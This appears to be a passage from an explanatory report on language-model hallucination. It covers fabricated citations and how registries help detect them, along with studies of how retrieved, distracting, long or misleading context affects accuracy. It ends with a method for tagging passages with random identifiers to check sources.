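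More reasoning had mixed effects. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning off and 25.7% at the highest setting, but it was higher at medium effort (33.5%) than at low (28.8%). Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting.

### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge, two postgraduate students labeled the claims in ten answers to research questions, just over 120 claims in all. The work took around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first.

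| Comparison | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on the content |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, an older method that reads search excerpts, and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three automatic judges agreed with people more often about whether a reference was right than about whether it supported the claim, because it is easier to judge whether a reference exists.

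The ranking of the judges is less certain than it looks in the table. The gap between HalluHard's judge and SAFE is about seven of some 120 claims, all from the same ten answers. The students labeled only research questions, so the judge's accuracy on law and medicine is unknown. A 12% disagreement could also move the rates by several points, particularly if the judge tends to err in one direction, for example by missing a supporting passage deep in a long paper. But a disagreement of that size couldn't plausibly explain a rate of 52%.

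Kevin Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with older models in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). They tested seven models on 800 medical questions and judged about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of responses. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

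The last two figures imply that unsupported statements cluster in the same responses. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, a response with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7^5), but more than half of GPT-4o's responses were fully supported. A reader who finds one unsupported statement in an answer therefore has good reason to check the rest.

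### Papers, DOIs, court cases and packages

Nobody keeps a complete list of the web addresses that have ever existed, so it is hard to tell whether a dead URL was ever real. Some other kinds of reference do have a registry. Publishers register a permanent DOI (digital object identifier) for an article. Software packages, the ready-made code that programmers install, have unique names in a public index.

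| Identifier | Where to look it up | What a match proves | What a failed lookup suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper title | Databases such as Crossref and PubMed | Someone has recorded a work with this title | Little by itself, since every database has gaps |
| DOI | The DOI system's own website | Some registered work has this identifier | An invention or a copying error |
| Court citation | CourtListener, Westlaw or LexisNexis | Some decision has this citation | An invention or an error, though unpublished decisions may be missing |
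| Package name | The programming language's index, such as PyPI for Python | Someone has registered the name | An invention, unless the owner has withdrawn the package |

For DOIs and packages, a failed lookup is much better evidence of invention than a dead URL is. A match doesn't prove that the source is real, because a model can attach a real DOI to a paper that doesn't exist, just as the invented *Varghese* decision carried another case's citation. The program therefore has to compare the title, authors and year in the registry with those in the answer.

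Titles are the least reliable because some databases build records out of other people's reference lists. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a paper that nobody wrote but that had a Google Scholar entry with 43 citations. It looked plausible because its supposed authors had published on similar subjects. A program that accepted any Google Scholar entry as proof would have passed it. Tay points out that such ghost references existed before language models.

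An audit that checks only references with an identifier can miss fabricated ones. Writing for the library of Singapore Management University, Tay summarizes two 2026 audits of published research. Topaz and colleagues tried to verify 97.1 million references that had PubMed numbers in biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabrications, or about one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references in four collections of papers and estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone, 36 times as many. The collections and years differ, but the restriction to PubMed numbers probably explains part of the gap, since an invented paper will often have no number to check.

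A URL check can show that a cited page exists, but not that it contains the words quoted from it. Rao and colleagues left quotations and invented bibliographic entries to separate study, so their URL rates cover neither. A program can search the cited page for the quoted words, which is far easier than judging whether the page supports a paraphrase. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, mentions an American order imposing more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. Looking up each case would have caught the nonexistent ones but missed any fabricated quotations attributed to real decisions.

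A similar gap between existence and support appears in software. In its programming questions, HalluHard checks for three kinds of invention: installing a package that does not exist, importing something that a real package does not contain, and calling a function that does not exist or giving it an option it does not accept. Searching the package index can reveal only the first kind. One of the benchmark's examples calls json.loads, a real Python function for reading data, with an invented option to ignore comments. Fan and colleagues found that errors in function calls were more common than bad imports or installations. Programmers have an advantage over readers of prose because running the code usually exposes a missing function at once.

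### The Stanford retest

Inventing whole papers may be largely a problem of older models. On 2 November 2026, Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, published a retest of 50 widely cited findings about language models. They ran each one on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to the results. (James Zou is also an author of the 2025 study of medical citations.)

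In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and then looked for every work it cited. With GPT-3.5, 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely made up a citation, though some still did. In a commentary published the next day, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) interprets the results as showing that the best current models' rate of fake citations is at or close to zero.

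Queen and Zou class this finding and 21 others as expired, meaning that by the end of September 2026 the fitted effect was at most a fifth of its original size. If the effect here is the share of fake citations, originally 55%, the finding could be classed as expired with 11% of citations, or about one in nine, still fake. A finding can also expire while the effect stays strong in particular models. The results for individual models are therefore better evidence than the label that the problem has shrunk.

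This seems to conflict with other studies from 2026. Rao and colleagues classed up to 13% of a system's URLs as invented, and Naser classed up to 57% of a model's citations as invented. Part of the difference is that the 13% figure comes from older systems. The September 2026 study of donated conversations found much lower rates, so the most recent evidence on URLs agrees fairly well with the retest.

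False alarms probably explain some of the rest. A real book missing from Naser's three databases can be counted as an invented reference, much as an unarchived page can be counted as an invented URL. Better models do not remove these errors.

The type of question also matters. A literature review on a broad topic lets the model choose its references, so it can stick to famous ones. HalluHard's questions about niche papers leave less choice, and two strong models from 2025 got 28% and 39% of their references wrong on that test without search. Queen and Zou's retest also points this way. It classes hallucinations in niche domains and invented package names as "weakened" rather than "expired", meaning that more than a fifth of the original effect remains.

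Counts of fake references in court filings and journals can stay high for some time after the newest models have stopped inventing references. The counts depend on the models people were using when they wrote, including free and outdated ones, and on how long a court or journal takes to publish.

The best models probably now seldom invent a whole paper on a familiar subject, and the risk is probably greater with obscure subjects, weaker models and no search. The retest of Walters and Wilder measured only whether the cited works exist, not how well they support the claims. If one citation in 200 is invented and one in five does not support its claim, an existence check can find at most one in 40 of the faulty citations. The check was more useful in 2023, when models invented many more citations.

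### When someone registers an invented name

A link to a nonexistent page wastes a reader's time but does little other harm unless someone else takes over the address. Only a site's owner can create an invented page on an existing site, but anyone can register an invented domain name, the part of the address that identifies the site, for a small fee. Most public package indexes likewise let anyone claim an unused name.

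An attacker can therefore look for names that models tend to invent, register one and use it to distribute harmful content. Models trained on similar text may suggest the same plausible name to many people, so the attacker does not have to contact the victims directly. When the name is that of a software package, security researchers call this slopsquatting. It is particularly dangerous with coding agents, AI systems that install packages and run code themselves, because installing a package can run the code in it.

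An existence check correctly fails the name before the registration but passes it afterwards, when following the link has become dangerous. Giving the model a tool to verify its own links doesn't help here, since the tool would find a live page.

Dates are more useful. Public records give the registration date of most domains, and package indexes list when each version came out. A domain registered after the model wrote its answer cannot have been the source of that answer, and one registered only weeks before the answer is suspicious. A tester who stores the date and result of the original check can also notice when a URL that used to fail starts to work. But an old registration doesn't prove that a name is safe, because attackers can register names early or buy existing ones. For software, it is safer to install only packages that a person has reviewed and put on an approved list.

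## Supplying context: what it improves and how it fails

Without context, a model has to recall a fact from training. When the prompt contains a passage that gives the fact, the model can copy or rephrase it. Each new token then depends partly on that passage, so a name that hardly appeared in training can become the most likely continuation. In HalluHard, web search lowered hallucination rates on research papers and medical guidelines by 23 to 56 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than the fall from 2,445 URLs to 48 in the 2023 experiment, because HalluHard's judge checked claims.

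Supplying context also introduces new errors, because the text may lack the answer, include misleading passages, run to hundreds of pages or contradict what the model learned in training.

### How a RAG system chooses the context

A RAG system first splits its documents into passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and scores every passage by cosine similarity:

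sim(q, d) = (e_q · e_d) / (‖e_q‖ × ‖e_d‖)

Here e_q is the question's vector and e_d is the passage's. The system puts the k passages with the highest scores into the prompt. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) used vectors of 384 numbers and k = 3. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each of the top twenty or so passages and sorts them again.

The score reflects a passage's subject and wording, not whether it contains the answer or is true. For the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", a sentence about the birth of Lincoln's eldest son in 1843 will probably score well. A larger k is more likely to include the right passage, but it also lets in more passages like that one.

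### A test with five conditions

A tester can measure how context affects a particular model by asking the same questions under five conditions and counting correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions in each. Because the questions stay the same, any change in the counts comes from the context or from chance. As with the earlier chess question, the right response depends on whether the model may use its own knowledge. In this example, the question is what California's minimum wage was on 1 January 2015, and the answer is $9.

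| Condition | Example of the context | Right response from the context alone | Right response if the model may also use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | (none) | Abstain | $9, or abstain |
| Relevant | The wage was $9 on 1 January 2015 | $9 | $9 |
| Partial | California raised its wage in 2014 and again in 2016 | Abstain | $9, or abstain |
| Mismatched | A text about continents | Abstain | $9, or abstain |
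| False | The wage was $10 on 1 January 2015 | $10, though this is wrong | $9, or point out the conflict |

The last row is awkward to score because a model that may use only the context has no basis for rejecting a false passage. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, accept that following a strict instruction means giving the false answer here, but still count that answer as factually wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, counts only an abstention as correct, even though he instructs the model to answer from the context alone. Both choices are defensible, and readers can apply either one to the raw counts for each condition.

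Setiawan's benchmark is the closest published precedent for this design. It tests three small models on the same questions with supportive, degraded, missing, misleading and no context. The "missing" passages ranked highly in the search but do not contain the answer, so they correspond to partial context in the table above. A program creates the misleading passages by replacing the correct answer in a real passage with another name, date or number of the same type.

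This replacement often fails. Setiawan got a clean false version for only 202 of 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and for 330 of 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require combining two passages. Those questions were also easier for the models than the rest, so the results with false context can be compared only with results for the same questions in the other conditions.

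Fasolino's study shows why it is important to check what the program actually changed. In an earlier version, a rounding rule always altered at least one passage, so the baseline he published as clean contained a false passage. In the corrected version, the program logged every edit. When he set it to change a number in all three passages, it did so in only 6% of cases, mostly because the passages had no suitable number.

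It also helps to compare the results question by question, because total scores don't show how many answers the context fixed and how many it spoiled. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right without context and 75 with it, the context may have fixed 15 answers and spoiled none, or fixed 25 and spoiled 10.

### The 2024 study of academic CVs

After their URL experiment, Feldman, Foulds and Pan recruited 56 academics to judge a model's answers about them. Each academic supplied a CV. A June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered three questions about each person, one each on their education, work history and publications. It answered each question once with only the person's name and institution and once with the CV in the prompt, for a total of 336 responses. The prompts asked for a numbered list of at most ten items, and each academic counted how many items were accurate, partly right, hallucinated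 or unhelpful.

| | With the CV | Without the CV |
|---|---|---|
| Items judged | 1,125 | 793 |
| Accurate | 93.95% | 7.31% |
| Partly right | 1.68% | 8.44% |
| Hallucinated | 2.04% | 55.35% |
| Unhelpful | 2.31% | 28.87% |

The judges knew the facts and assessed the content, so their assessments are much better evidence than the URL count. The benefit is far too large to be due to chance.

The design favored context, however. The model was unlikely to have learned about most of these careers in training, and with the CV it mainly had to copy entries from the right section. Feldman and colleagues describe the CV as a best-case stand-in for search results. The judges could also tell which answers had used their CV, though that could hardly explain a difference this large.

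Feldman and colleagues write that context made a correct answer about 18 times as likely. Their percentages give a smaller ratio:

93.95 / 7.31 = 12.9

The 18 probably comes from dividing the raw counts of accurate items, about 1,057 with the CV and 58 without it, which gives 18.2. That ratio doesn't adjust for the lists produced with the CV having more items in total.

The 68 items that were not accurate (6% of items) came from only 21 of the 168 responses with a CV (12.5%). Feldman and colleagues sorted these 21 responses into five types.

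Eight responses fell under **noisy context**, where the model started with the right section and then ran on into the next. For one academic, the model correctly listed degrees from three universities under education, then added seven jobs, apparently to reach the ten-item maximum. A factuality check would have missed this error because the jobs were real.

In four responses, the instruction did not match the context. An undergraduate with no publications had listed an unpublished poster instead, and the model replied that it could not "generate that story". Another person's CV never mentioned the institution named in the question, and the model replied that it was missing. These replies were unhelpful but not hallucinations, and the ones that pointed out the missing institution were arguably correct.

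Four responses showed **context-based synthesis**. In one, the person's work history was empty, and the model filled it with ten invented jobs, from volunteer work at a counseling center in 2006 to a current research post at Florida State University. The model drew on the person's education and publications, which made the sequence believable.

Unusual formatting led to errors in four responses. In one long CV, the dates came after each job's description, right above the title of the next job, and the model attached the dates to the wrong job.

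The context was incomplete for one response. Someone had entered only a DOI for a publication, which the model could not look up. The model repeated the information it had, and the person judged the answer incomplete.

The invented job history is the most serious of these errors. A model without the CV would also have made up jobs, but those would have been easier to recognize as wrong. Here, a reader who checked the surrounding facts, such as the degrees and papers, would have found them correct. Four such responses are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the model is long out of date. Later researchers have tested the same situation on a much larger scale.

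### Text that lacks the answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The answer need not be true, so a program can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer. A context on the right subject can still be insufficient. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

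Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label thousands of cases, after finding that it matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then tested several 2024 models on three sets of questions with retrieved text. In one set, the text was insufficient for 55% of the questions.

Adding text made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop was desirable, because the text made many of the questions answerable. But when the text was insufficient, the models still often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text raises a model's confidence. That would explain the invented job history, although they did not test the explanation directly.

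Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would lose many good answers, because the leading models answered between 35% and 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, sometimes the text filled a gap in what they had learned, and on yes/no questions they could guess. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence and abstaining below a threshold. At the same coverage, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 10 percentage points, though in some cases it did no better than confidence alone. Training models to say "I don't know" was less reliable, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

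Newer models vary enormously on this kind of question. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 models whose weights anyone can download. He generated documents from a database of fictional facts, so he knew exactly what they contained, and included questions about people and things that appear nowhere in them. Any specific answer to such a question is an invention. (Roig works for an AI vendor, Kamiwaza AI, but has released the raw outputs.)

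With about 32,000 tokens of documents, GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented answers, 1.2%. The median model's rate was about 26%, even though Roig reported each model at its best setting. A model that was good at finding facts could still invent answers often. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about facts in a single document, but it invented answers to 53% of the questions that had no answer in the documents. A test that supplied only relevant context would have missed this problem.

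### Passages that distract

Retrieval often returns the right passage together with several wrong ones. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading a wrong passage is. They gave a model the question and one passage without the answer, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not help. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

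DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

Researchers called a distractor passage hard if its score was above 0.8 and weak if it was below 0.2, then put each kind next to a passage that did contain the answer. Across seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a weak distractor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points and a hard one by 6 to 11.5 points. The largest model lost about 6 points with hard distractors.

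In one example, a small model, Falcon-3-3B, was given two passages and asked which movie features the song "On the Road Again". One passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, the right answer. The other described a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, although the passage called that claim incorrect.

A better search engine does not solve this problem and can make part of it worse. Amiraz and colleagues found that wrong passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those lower down, and that after adding a reranker, the wrong passages still near the top were even more distracting. A wrong passage that a reranker scores highly is also likely to mislead the model. Rerankers also bring up more of the right passages, so this finding is not a reason to avoid them. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*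 (2025) gives examples in which a distracting passage spoiled the answer even though the right passages were at the top of the list and the distracting one was lower down.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models with either a random document or a "hard negative" added, the latter being a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question's subject without helping to answer it. These are the accuracy figures for three sets of questions that require retrieved information.

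| Model and question set | No added text | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SealQA | 65.6% | 65.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MultihopRAG | 84.0% | 81.0% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Musique | 87.3% | 85.0% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, SealQA | 60.4% | 51.2% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MultihopRAG | 70.0% | 41.0% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Musique | 80.0% | 69.0% | 67.2% |
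| gpt-oss-120b, SealQA | 60.4% | 53.4% | 37.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MultihopRAG | 77.0% | 74.0% | 72.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Musique | 85.0% | 74.0% | 64.3% |

Random documents barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro here, but it lost about 50 points with hard negatives on two of the sets. DeepSeek-R1 did worst on MultihopRAG with random documents, which is hard to explain and suggests some caution about individual results. The fall of up to 80% that Lee and colleagues highlight comes from a small model and from a type of average that one very low score can drag down. They measured only accuracy, so the drop could reflect abstentions as well as invented answers.

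Some newer models resist distraction much better, at least in logic puzzles. *QMFOL* (2026) reports that adding 20 irrelevant rules to a puzzle lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy only from 99.7% to 98.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 85.9% to 76.6%. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the open-weight models coped with 32 irrelevant rules, and a few made no errors with 128. Rules in a puzzle are easier to tell apart than passages on the same subject, so these results may not apply to RAG. Neither paper tested the strongest current models, such as GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4.

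Distraction can build up in agents that search several times. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that a false claim from one step can become context for the next search or reasoning step. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that giving models tools and several steps improved their results on clean input but worsened them when the input contained distracting text.

Training helps more than prompting. Amiraz and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples full of hard distractors. On Natural Questions cases where no passage contained the answer, its accuracy rose from 13% to 32%, compared with 21% after training on ordinary search results. When a passage did contain the answer, its accuracy was about 3 points lower than after ordinary training. Lee and colleagues started with a small model whose average score with hard negatives was 24.6. Training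 that rewarded correct answers raised the score to 31.5, and also rewarding the model for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4. A prompt that warned the model about noise raised it only to 25.0.

### Long context

Many models now accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so developers may want to skip the search and supply every document. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether length by itself reduces performance. For short problems, they put the necessary information at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and filled the space between with unrelated essays. Separately, they checked whether the model could recite the information word for word.

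With 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited the information perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, about as often as with the short versions, but its accuracy fell by 24%. The model could find the text but not use it properly. In another version, Du and colleagues used 25,000 blank spaces as filler. A model then repeated that x1 = 100 and x2 = x1, but concluded that it did not have the value of x2. A user would see this as a false abstention rather than a hallucination.

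Results for the larger models in that test varied widely. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 1 point on the multiple-choice problems and 7 on school mathematics, while Gemini gained 6 on the mathematics. Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on the multiple-choice problems, which is so far from the other results that a quirk of the prompt or the scoring seems likely. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

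Roig's study measures invention directly, and on newer models. Of the 26 models that he tested with both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents, 19 invented more answers at the greater length. The median change was a rise of about 4 points, but the spread was wide:

| Invented answers | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
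| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.7% | 53.9% | not tested |

Roig stresses that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but only 11 models were tested at that length, and they did not include four of the five with the lowest rates at 128,000 tokens. Longer collections also contain more documents that resemble each other, so his figures combine the effects of length and distraction.

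Single results can also be unstable. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), an earlier study with the same method, found that Qwen3 Next's rate fell from 40.9% at 32,000 tokens to 9.6% at 128,000, whereas the table shows a rise. GLM 4.6's collapse at 200,000 tokens is more credible because it appeared in both studies.

Among closed models, *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were about equally good at spotting problems among 50 irrelevant documents. Both got worse with 100, and Claude's performance fell much more. It is therefore safest to test a model at the context length it will have in use, whatever length its developer advertises.

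The simplest remedy is to shorten the prompt. Du and colleagues had the model first copy out the relevant information and then answer from a new prompt containing only that text and the question. This raised GPT-4o's already high score on a long-context benchmark by up to 4 points. If the model misses a relevant passage in the first step, though, that passage won't be in the prompt it answers from.

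### Conflict with what the model learned

Supplied text may contradict what the model learned in training, and either can be right. The model should use a hospital's new dosing rule instead of an older one from training, but it should not accept a spam page's wrong answer about a country's capital.

Even when the context is right, a model can still answer from its training. Addlesee (2024), in *Grounding LLMs to In-prompt Instructions*, tested this with healthcare and finance information that the models could not have seen. A prompt designed to keep the model to the supplied facts improved accuracy by 12% on average and by up to 28%. Feldman and colleagues also relay an anecdote about translations of news about the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. Models often turned the balloon into something more advanced, such as a hypersonic spy plane, perhaps because so much earlier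 reporting had dealt with China's technology.

When the context is wrong, a strict instruction to follow it makes answers worse. Wang and colleagues measured how easily misleading context displaces correct knowledge in six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an option to abstain, and examined those that a model answered correctly without context. They then supplied one of two passages that pointed to the same wrong answer, one false and the other true but out of scope. For the minimum-wage question above, the false passage would give the 2016 wage as the wage for 2015, while the out-of-scope passage would correctly give the wage for 2016.

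| Context supplied | Models chose the wrong answer it pointed to |
|---|---|
| False passage alone | 75.4% |
| True passage about the wrong year, place or person, alone | 29.3% |
| False passage and correct passage | 21.0% |
| Out-of-scope passage and correct passage | 0.9% |

The 29.3% is probably more relevant to ordinary RAG systems, because a search can easily return last year's figure. OLMo 2 accounts for a good part of it, and the other five models averaged 20.6%. Fact-checking the passage would not reveal the problem, since everything in it is true.

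Some of the "known" answers were lucky guesses. In a smaller sample, the share of correct answers that changed after the false passage was added fell from 71% to 55% when Wang and colleagues kept only questions that a model got right under three different orders of the options. The passage apparently had less effect on answers that the models reliably got right.

Adding a correct passage was the most effective remedy in this test, but it worked much less well when the false passage came first. The models then chose the false answer 38% of the time, compared with 4% when the correct passage came first. Because the passages followed the question in the prompt, the first passage was also the closest to the question, and either position may explain the effect. Either way, a false page at the top of the search results is more likely to mislead a model than one further down, so testers should try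 both orders. Telling the models to use only applicable context and otherwise abstain also lowered the error rates, mostly by making them abstain.

Fasolino's results show that wrong context can also cost answers without planting false ones. He gave a small version of Llama 3.1 three passages per question and altered some of them. Among questions that the model got right with clean passages, it failed 36% with one altered passage, 54% with two and 72% with three. But with all three altered, it repeated a planted falsehood in only 15% of its answers and abstained in 63%. (Some answers did both.)

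### Does irrelevant context reduce hallucination?

Feldman and colleagues concluded from their 2023 URL counts that even unrelated context substantially reduces hallucination. Fasolino's control runs test this more directly because he scored the answers. He asked 37 questions, mostly about well-known people and places, over 147 runs in each condition.

| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
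| No context | 83.7% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| Retrieved context, unaltered | 77.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Irrelevant context | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Irrelevant text eliminated both wrong and correct answers, even though the model could answer most of these questions correctly without it. Even properly retrieved context lowered accuracy by 6 points. When Fasolino asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers without context and replied "Not enough information" with it.

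The instruction probably matters more here than the irrelevant text. When Fasolino supplied context, he told the model to answer only from the passages and otherwise to reply that it did not have enough information, but without context he told it to answer from its own knowledge. A no-context prompt that also offered "Not enough information" might have prevented some of the wrong answers while keeping most of the correct ones. Neither Fasolino nor Feldman and colleagues tried this, so their results cannot show that the irrelevant text itself helps.

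A model restricted to the context may also abstain when the text is on the right subject but lacks the answer. In Setiawan's test, small models told to use only the context answered at most 3.6% of such questions in five of six combinations of model and question set, and 26.7% in the sixth. The required output format had a field for "answer" or "abstain", which probably encouraged abstention. In tests by Joren and colleagues, by contrast, models abstained less when given retrieved text, and often answered wrongly when that text was insufficient.

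The claim therefore holds when the text is clearly off-topic and the model treats it as the only permitted source. It fails when the text is close enough to the topic to suggest an answer, as the minimum wage for the wrong year does. Even where the claim holds, the model gives fewer wrong answers because it abstains. Abstaining is an improvement on questions the model cannot answer anyway, but on Fasolino's questions it reduced coverage from 100% to zero, and the model lost about five correct answers for every wrong one it avoided.

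## Tagging passages and checking the tags in the answer

A model with the right passage in its prompt may still answer from its training or from a different passage, and the wording of the answer rarely shows which source it used. If the passages are tagged, a program can partly check the source by comparing the tags in the answer with the ones it issued.

### The procedure

1. Split the context into passages, which can be single sentences or longer.
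2. Draw a different random number for each passage and store the list.
3. Insert each number as a tag at the end of its passage.
4. Ask the question, and instruct the model to repeat the tag of the supporting passage after each sentence.
5. Extract the tags from the answer and look each one up in the stored list.
6. Accept or flag the answer by a rule chosen in advance.
7. Remove the tags before showing the answer, or turn them into links to the passages.

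A short prompt might read:

> Answer from the passages below. After each sentence, repeat the tag of every passage that supports it. If the passages do not contain the answer, reply "Not in the passages" and give no tags.
>
> California's minimum wage rose to $9 an hour on 1 July 2014 (source 4182). The next rise, to $10, came on 1 January 2016 (source 7305). Some cities set a higher minimum (source 2968).
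>
> What was California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015?

A good response would be:

> California's minimum wage was $9 an hour on 1 January 2015 (source 4182) (source 7305).

The program finds both numbers on its list and removes them from the sentence before showing it to the user. The answer needs both passages, because source 4182 gives the wage from July 2014 and source 7305 rules out another rise before 2016.

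Tags can be hard to extract because a model may change their format. When GPT-4 replied that a text about continents did not cover the chess queen, it listed the tags as bare numbers. A pattern that matches only the form "(source 2342)" would not find or remove them, while one that matches any four-digit number would also match the year 2015. The simplest fix is to use letters in the tags or avoid numbers that appear in the context or the question. It is also best to use new tags for every request, since a model can copy an old one from earlier in the conversation.

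### How often an invented tag would match

Suppose the program draws n tags at random from M possible identifiers. A single invented tag then matches one of them with probability n / M. If the model invents k different tags, the chance that at least one matches is approximately:

1 − (1 − n / M)^k

| Tags in the context | Possible identifiers | One invented tag | Five invented tags |
|---|---|---|---|
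| 16 | 9,000 (four digits) | 0.18% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 (four digits) | 11% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 900,000 (six digits) | 0.11% | 0.6% |

Four digits are enough for a context of 16 sentences. Current models can easily handle a context of 1,000 sentences, for which four digits are too few but six are enough.

The formula holds even if the model doesn't guess at random. The model may well favor numbers such as 1234, but the program drew its tags without regard to that preference. The formula doesn't work with serial numbers, because if the passages are numbered 1 to 5, almost any small number the model makes up will match.

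Even with random tags, a match shows only that the model copied a tag, not that the passage supports the sentence. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) asked six models 67 veterinary questions and required a source identifier and a copied excerpt for each claim. Only 60 of the 12,653 citations (0.5%) had an identifier that did not exist. But the share of excerpts that appeared word for word on the cited lines ranged from 93.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 41.5% for Mistral Small 4.

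Many of the mismatches were harmless. GPT-5.4 often shortened its excerpts with an ellipsis, and allowing for that raised its share of matching excerpts from 80.2% to 94.5%. But an automatic classifier classified more than 14% of Mistral Small's excerpts as fabricated. Only 2.1% of the model's identifiers were invalid, so checking identifiers alone would have missed most of the fabrication.

### Four acceptance rules

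Feldman and colleagues required only one valid tag per response. Stricter rules require a tag for every sentence, an exact quotation from the tagged passage, or an entailment check, which tests whether the passage implies the sentence.

Two responses show how the rules differ. One is GPT-4's reply about the queen, which has 16 valid tags. The other is an invented wrong answer to the question above. It gives California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 as $10 an hour and includes the tag for source 7305.

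| Rule | Reply about the queen | Wrong answer of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| One valid tag per response | Accepts | Accepts |
| One valid tag per sentence | Rejects, since two of the three sentences have no tag | Accepts |
| Tag and exact quotation | Rejects, since it quotes nothing | Accepts, if the model copies the passage correctly |
| Tag and entailment check | Rejects | Rejects, if the check works |

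The queen reply is an abstention, but the one-tag rule classifies it as a grounded answer and the other rules classify it as a faulty one. A system therefore has to recognize abstentions before it applies any of these rules, which is why the sample prompt specifies a fixed phrase and no tags for them.

The wrong wage passes three of the four rules because the model has copied a real tag and could quote a real sentence. The error is applying the 2016 figure to 2015. The entailment check can catch this only if the sentence being checked includes the date or the check also covers the question. Otherwise, "It was $10 an hour" would look well supported.

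Tags also appeared on text unrelated to the context when a prompt overrode it, and tags cannot detect false source text.

### From a quotation to full support

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how many claims survive as the rule gets stricter. They gave 14 models sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with 222 questions that the guidelines could answer. The prompt told the models to follow each claim with the identifier of a section and a short quotation from it. These are the percentages of all claims for six of the models:

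| Model | Has a citation | Has a verified quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Quotation or other supplied text fully supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
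| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

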